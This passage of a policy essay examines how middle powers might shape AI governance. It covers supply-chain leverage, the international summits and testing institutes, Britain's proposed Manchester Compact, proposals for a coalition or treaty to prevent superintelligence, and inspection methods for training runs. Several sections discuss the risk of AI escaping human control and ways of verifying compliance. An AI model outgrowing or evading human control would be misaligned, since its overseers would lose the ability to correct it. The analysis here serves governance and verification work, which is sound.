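Some analysts want middle powers to bargain with what they control. Liu argues that ASML gives the Netherlands more weight than its diplomacy would suggest, which lends some support to this approach. The EU also has a legal tool for this, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Since December 2023 it has allowed the EU to restrict trade, including exports, when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. The Council decides by qualified majority whether such coercion has occurred. In January 2026 Macron pressed the EU to use the instrument when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat before the EU acted.

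The best evidence for this approach comes from China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some car plants outside China ran short of them. That summer the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a trade truce. Control over a supply can therefore change American policy if the shortage comes quickly and the country imposing it can endure the response.

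Middle powers are poorly placed to meet the second condition. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint project by middle powers could lead Washington to attach conditions to sales of AI processors, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips and chip equipment, or use its security relationships to discourage participation. South Korea and Japan host American troops because of threats from North Korea and China, so neither could treat a trade dispute with the United States as purely commercial.

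ASML's monopoly did not protect the Netherlands from Chinese retaliation in 2025. That September, the Dutch government took powers over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned manufacturer of simple, cheap chips, because it feared that the owner was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and carmakers on several continents soon faced shortages of the chips. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it those powers.

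Brookings argues that middle powers should not use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. That advice is sensible for most disputes, but governments hold back only if they have some fear of the consequences, and Washington showed little when it issued the June order against Anthropic. An ally that publicly rules out any response may make such orders more likely.

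### Reducing the dependence

Chatham House recommends four strategies for gaining more control over AI: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. The Netherlands has specialised, Britain has mostly aligned with one superpower, and Kazakhstan has hedged. Chatham House does not think any country, even the United States or China, can be fully self-sufficient.

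Brookings develops the third strategy into a plan it calls "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, but each would keep control over how its own hospitals, railways or factories used the results. They would continue to buy American processors and would use open Chinese models where they could do so safely. The plan concentrates on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there and accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Members would therefore aim at uses such as power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs.

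Raising enough money would be difficult. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI infrastructure. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large computing centres with at most €10 billion of public money, hoping to attract another €20 billion from investors. Brookings therefore puts more weight on purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, and a firm promise to buy from the shared project would let companies borrow against future income. Binding early orders helped Airbus grow. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital and no product that a single body was responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

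The Japanese project Noetra, which has 44 investors, shows how much middle powers would still depend on the United States. It is developing models for robots and factories, but plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the United States could restrict. Noetra expects its first large model around the 2028 fiscal year, and Europe's new computing centres will probably not open before mid-2028, so the proposal cannot protect anyone from an American order in the near term.

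Even limited computing capacity of their own could make a chokepoint more useful to middle powers. Suppose a group of them stops maintaining the machines that make chips for American companies, and the plants can run for 12 weeks before output falls. The United States responds by cutting off cloud services, which the group's hospitals and banks can manage without for 2 weeks. The group would suffer for 10 weeks before chip output fell, so Washington would have little reason to believe the threat. If the group had enough computing power and usable models of its own to last 20 weeks, chip output would fall 8 weeks before the group ran short. Investors would react on the first day in either case, which would shorten the real times on both sides, but which side runs short first would still matter.

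Those who want to use chokepoints and those who want to pool capacity therefore need each other's policies more than they usually admit. Stocks of processors, contracts with several cloud companies and open models as a fallback would help a middle power hold out. It could arrange most of these well before 2028, and they would be useful even if it never threatened to use a chokepoint.

Brookings suggests that members of a shared project decide major spending by supermajority, so that no single government could hold out for concessions. That would avoid the problem Russia created in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it would not remove outside pressure on each government. Japan and South Korea would have to be central to the project, and both are founding members of Pax Silica. If Washington ever sent its letter and applied it to middle-power projects, they would be among the first to have to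 choose.

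## Could middle powers begin an agreement on the most dangerous AI without the superpowers?

Middle powers could begin such an agreement, since no rule stops a group of states from signing a treaty among themselves. They started or hosted most of today's international efforts on the most dangerous AI, but none of these efforts legally limits what a developer may build. Under the most detailed plan for going further without the United States and China, members would restrict trade with both countries until the two joined. No government has publicly offered to sign it. Middle powers have a better chance of testing models and checking promises that the superpowers make to each other, although that also requires the superpowers' cooperation.

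### Four summits

Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Every host since then has also been a middle power.

| Summit | Host | Main text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
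| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Statement by about 60 countries | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Declaration by more than 80 countries | No major AI power |

The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and both superpowers signed it. In Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. The signatories included Mistral, Cohere, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as well as the large American companies. This was the most specific promise from the summits, but each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has kept to them.

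The Paris summit gave more attention to jobs, energy and access to AI. Britain refused to sign its statement, saying it was unclear about global governance and did too little to address national security. The United States objected more generally to regulation. Both countries supported the New Delhi declaration, which was mainly about spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary cooperation. American support returned partly because the summits had moved away from the danger that Britain started them to discuss.

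### Testing, science and the UN

In 2023, Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Other governments followed, and the institutes formed a network in 2024. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, and Germany takes part only through the EU. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

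Britain is unusually strong in testing AI models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But AISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot stop a release.

The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain provides the staff. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the second came out in February 2026 without American backing. Governments that cannot examine the best models themselves can at least cite the report in negotiations, but it doesn't recommend policies.

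In August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, which addresses a common complaint about the summits, but its mandate excludes military AI and provides only for a summary by the co-chairs. Brookings judged in a briefing that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), that the season's meetings had shown the two superpowers moving further apart.

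None of these efforts legally binds a developer. The EU's AI Act does, but it sets no limit on how powerful a model may be.

### Britain's plan to work with its peers

In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed working more closely with other middle powers. Kendall (2026) argued in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that a country gains leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner". She wanted allies to invest together in parts of the AI industry where they shared an advantage, and to work together on AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

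The existing partnerships were uneven. Kendall said Britain's agreement with Canada already included work on AI security, but her main German example was a £6 million project on quantum technology. Her best argument was AISI's test of Anthropic's Mythos model that month. The institute had confirmed that the model could find unknown software flaws, and other governments wanted to learn how the institute had tested it.

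Kendall promised that in July the network of institutes would publish best practice on evaluating models, and it did so after meeting in Seoul. This was useful because governments that test models in different ways cannot easily compare their findings. But the United States belongs to the network, so the middle powers were not acting without it. The four countries have announced no joint institute or common rules for developers. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still described such cooperation as something Britain should help to advance.

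A change of prime minister in Britain interrupted the plan. Keir Starmer resigned in June, and Andy Burnham succeeded him in July. By then, a technology deal with the United States that was supposed to bring £150 billion of investment had reportedly been paused, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The paper advised the new government to rely less on closeness to the United States and to share technology with other countries in the same position.

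### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to get an agreement that includes both superpowers. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from AISI, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them.

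The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for what Burnham calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

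The second and third aims resemble what several developers already do voluntarily, but the first could be much more demanding. In its letter, AISI also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Some work would have to stop if the compact required such evidence before a company trained a larger model, but companies could sign it and continue that work if it only stated the aim.

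Burnham hopes leaders will sign in November 2027 but accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit in mid-December 2026. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, describes agreement on technical standards as Britain's first task in the G20 and mentions disagreements within the British government.

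President Trump has already dismissed the idea. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain is building an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), a report on Burnham's first UN speech. The partnership gives Burnham a reason to avoid an open quarrel with Trump, and it may make Britain look less neutral to China.

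Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global safeguards, but argues that Britain needs both superpowers to agree. That is probably right for a rule meant to stop anyone from losing control of AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But this position leaves Britain with little to do if either superpower refuses, unless middle powers can change that government's mind.

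### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a way for middle powers to begin an agreement without the superpowers. They consider a country that cannot win a race to superintelligence. If the race continues, that country can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. They call this the "Vassal's Wager", and it also depends on the winner keeping control of its own AI. They conclude that most middle powers would be safer if nobody built superintelligence, and that middle powers should work together to prevent it.

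The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to confront a superpower in a group too small to matter. On rough 2025 figures, with output at market exchange rates, these groups would do as follows:

| Members | Share of output | Share of population | In force? |
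|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

Rich American allies would easily meet the economic condition but fall far short on population, so they would need India or several other large developing countries. India would be hard to recruit because it has joined Pax Silica.

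Members would also have to accept limits. The proposal is meant to work alongside a separate system for verifying that nobody is developing superintelligence, and it suggests using part of a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Members would tightly control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members.

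The agreement would define in advance which kinds of AI research would trigger penalties and what those penalties would be. They would begin with stronger export controls and escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalties together, so that a superpower could not easily single out one member for retaliation. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

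Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow because each new member would add to the disadvantages of staying outside. A superpower might eventually join to turn the coalition's pressure on its rival. If the United States joined, for example, China would face American sanctions as well as the coalition's, and would have a strong reason to follow. The strategy depends on starting early, because a government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept almost any temporary loss for a chance at permanent dominance.

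### The draft led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's own plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the United States and China lead a coalition from the start instead of joining one begun by middle powers. Both approaches are motivated by the danger of superhuman AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds it with present methods.

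The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Some existing models already exceed the draft's limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

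Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about half its peak speed in a common training format, reaching the upper limit would take about four years:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 5 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

The same group of chips could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks. For runs of that size, the agreement would depend more on companies reporting honestly and on whistleblowers.

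An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify because of ASML's chipmaking machines, but no middle power would have a guaranteed seat.

Middle powers would still matter to the plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most other states to join a coalition led by both superpowers, and propose sanctions against the rest.

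MIRI's plan would have enough power to enforce its rules, but the United States and China would first have to want it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The middle-power plan can begin without those two countries, but it would need to build enough power to enforce its rules as it proceeds.

### Bargaining for access instead

Most American allies are currently trying to keep their access to advanced AI instead of trying to stop its development. The table compares the three strategies:

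| | Middle-power coalition | MIRI's draft | Bargaining for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Middle powers | United States and China | Each ally, alone or through the G7 |
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence | Delay it until it is safe | Keep using the best models |
| Main pressure | Trade restrictions and sanctions | The superpowers' combined influence | Markets, supplies and testing skills |
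| Needed from Washington at the start | Nothing | Leadership | Permission |

Bargaining for access can bring benefits soon. A hospital or bank can use a better model this year, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prevent a harm that many ministers still consider remote. Bargaining also leaves governments room to change course. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sets out four scenarios for middle powers because the future is uncertain, and most governments will be reluctant to rely entirely on one of them.

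But access does not protect a country from an AI system that its developer cannot control. Continued access also depends on American permission, as the order against Anthropic showed in June. Governments would find it hard to pursue both strategies at once, since they would be asking Washington for its best models while preparing to restrict imports of American AI services.

Unless coalition members had adequate models of their own, even the first step of the plan would therefore deprive their companies of tools that competitors elsewhere could keep using. The proposal would be easier to adopt if the import restrictions started with the most dangerous services and left ordinary ones alone.

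### Would the coalition hold?

The coalition would also face direct American pressure. Washington could threaten one member with tariffs and offer another an exemption. Canada sells about 70 percent of its exported goods to the United States, so it would lose more from American tariffs than from almost any penalty the coalition could impose. Sharing the cost of retaliation would help only if the other members could quickly buy what Canada no longer sold to Americans.

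In an online discussion of the proposal, one of its authors agreed that this was a good objection and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. These might hold an existing coalition together, but they would also discourage cautious governments from joining.

His other answer was that governments would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. Leaders who expected even the best outcome to leave their state under permanent American domination would be hard to bribe. That is plausible, but few governments seem to be anywhere near that convinced. In April, Kendall called proposals to pause AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. Seven months later Burnham warned of a loss of human control, which shows how quickly a government's view can change. But Burnham has asked for safeguards and better testing,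 and has not proposed stopping development.

A later government could also decide to leave the agreement. The five states that left the landmine treaty had supported the ban for years before their view of Russia changed. A superintelligence agreement would have to survive elections in dozens of countries while its members paid for it every year without seeing the disaster it was meant to prevent.

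The threshold for starting also measures economic output, which is the wrong kind of power. A coalition with 20 percent of world output would be smaller than the American economy, at about 26 percent, and only slightly larger than the Chinese one, at about 17 percent. The supplies it controls might matter more than its size. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the plants that make them and cloud access. A coalition with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control important parts of chip production, but the largest cloud companies would still be American. The proposal would be stronger if it took effect only after certain supplier countries had joined.

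Critics of the plan also doubt that there is enough time. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The author who replied agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the plan included stronger measures. He thought economic pressure could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

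### Verification and the risk of war

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports William Hague's view that unverified arms control harms the states that comply with it. The convention has no inspection system, and after it opened for signature in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments that had given up such weapons learned the full extent of the Soviet programme only from defectors.

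Inspectors could visit data centres and check chips in the coalition's member countries, but members would have to assess the activities of American and Chinese companies without those companies' consent. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether its processors are running models for customers or training a more capable one. Developers publish some information and Britain's AISI sees more, but an American company could end that access as soon as Britain joined the coalition.

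Middle powers also rely heavily on American intelligence, and the United States would be unlikely to help them build a case for sanctions against itself. The coalition would therefore risk acting on weak evidence or waiting for proof until it was too late. Hague's objection would also apply to the coalition's members, since they would have given up advanced AI research while their rivals continued it.

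The right to self-defence would be the most dangerous part of the agreement. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments reject force against a threat that is not yet imminent. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Training a model is further from an armed attack than many weapons programmes, and a treaty among some states cannot change what the Charter allows them to do to states outside the treaty.

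The most likely targets would also be in two nuclear-armed states. Most potential members have no nuclear weapons, and many rely on American protection. NATO members would be claiming a right to strike an ally that has troops on their territory. Even if no member ever attacked, a superpower might move its data centres underground or treat preparations for an attack as a reason to strike first.

The author who answered critics thought military deterrence had a good chance of working. He did not explain how a coalition would destroy enough computing capacity without starting a wider war, so there is little reason to rely on deterrence. The economic measures do not depend on the military clause. Without that clause, the agreement would be weaker against a determined superpower but much easier for a democratic government to sign.

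### Middle powers as inspectors

The United States and China could agree to limit dangerous AI and let other countries check that both complied. Each would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing secrets, so inspectors from a third country might be easier to accept. Such an agreement is less hypothetical since their September summit at the White House, where they began the talks covered in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

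In 1986 six middle powers (Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania) offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing and was receptive, but the United States wanted to keep testing and did not take up the offer. Trusted inspectors can make it easier for rivals to accept a limit, but only if both already want one.

The access that inspectors need depends on the promise they are checking:

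| Promise | Access needed |
|---|---|
| A released model refuses dangerous requests | Ordinary use of the model, with many attempts |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, and permission to train it further |
| A training run stayed below a limit | Records of the run, saved copies of the model and processors to repeat parts of it |
| Nobody is training a model in secret | The location of chips, electricity data and entry to data centres |

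AISI has experience running the first two kinds of test on American models. It can also test Chinese models that anyone can download, but those tests do not show what Chinese developers keep private. To check the last two promises, inspectors would need access that no government is known to have given a foreign institute.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check a training run in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each one, so that it cannot replace them later. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations. If the results don't match, the record is false. Suppose a developer has falsified 2 percent of the intervals and inspectors repeat 100 of them. Their chance of finding at least one false interval is:

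1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent

Repeating 200 would raise it to about 98 percent. The method can catch a false record of a declared run, but inspectors would still have to find any processors the developer had not declared.

The developer would also want to keep its model secret. Britain and Norway faced a similar problem in 2007, when they began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a container held a warhead. They built a detector that measured the radiation but showed only a red or green light, so inspectors learned nothing about the design. Inspectors of AI could run their checks on a sealed computer inside the developer's building and take away only a yes or no. Both sides would need to trust that computer, which is hard when each suspects the other of hiding code in hardware.

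Scher and colleagues put special weight on independent checks by the United States and China, and want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first. That seems realistic, because neither superpower is likely to rely entirely on another country's word for its security. Middle powers could still supply equipment, host a joint laboratory or give a third opinion when the two disagreed.

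Even rival companies within one country find it hard to agree to inspect each other's AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026. Those models were already on sale, so the companies would have risked far less than a government that opened its most secret training runs to foreigners.

Britain has the most experience of testing but would struggle to look neutral to China because of its alliance and new defence partnership with the United States. A mixed team might be more acceptable. After the Korean War, one side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to supervise the armistice, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. But the teams could not force either side to cooperate, and in 1956 the American-led command ended their inspections in the South, accusing the North of obstructing inspections on its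 own territory.

Middle powers could prepare for this role before Washington and Beijing agree on anything. They could train inspectors, test sealed equipment on their own data centres and let China examine the designs. This would cost far less than sanctions, and the results would also help them check their own developers. Preparation may matter because Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) expects that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to invent an inspection method and would probably use one that already worked.
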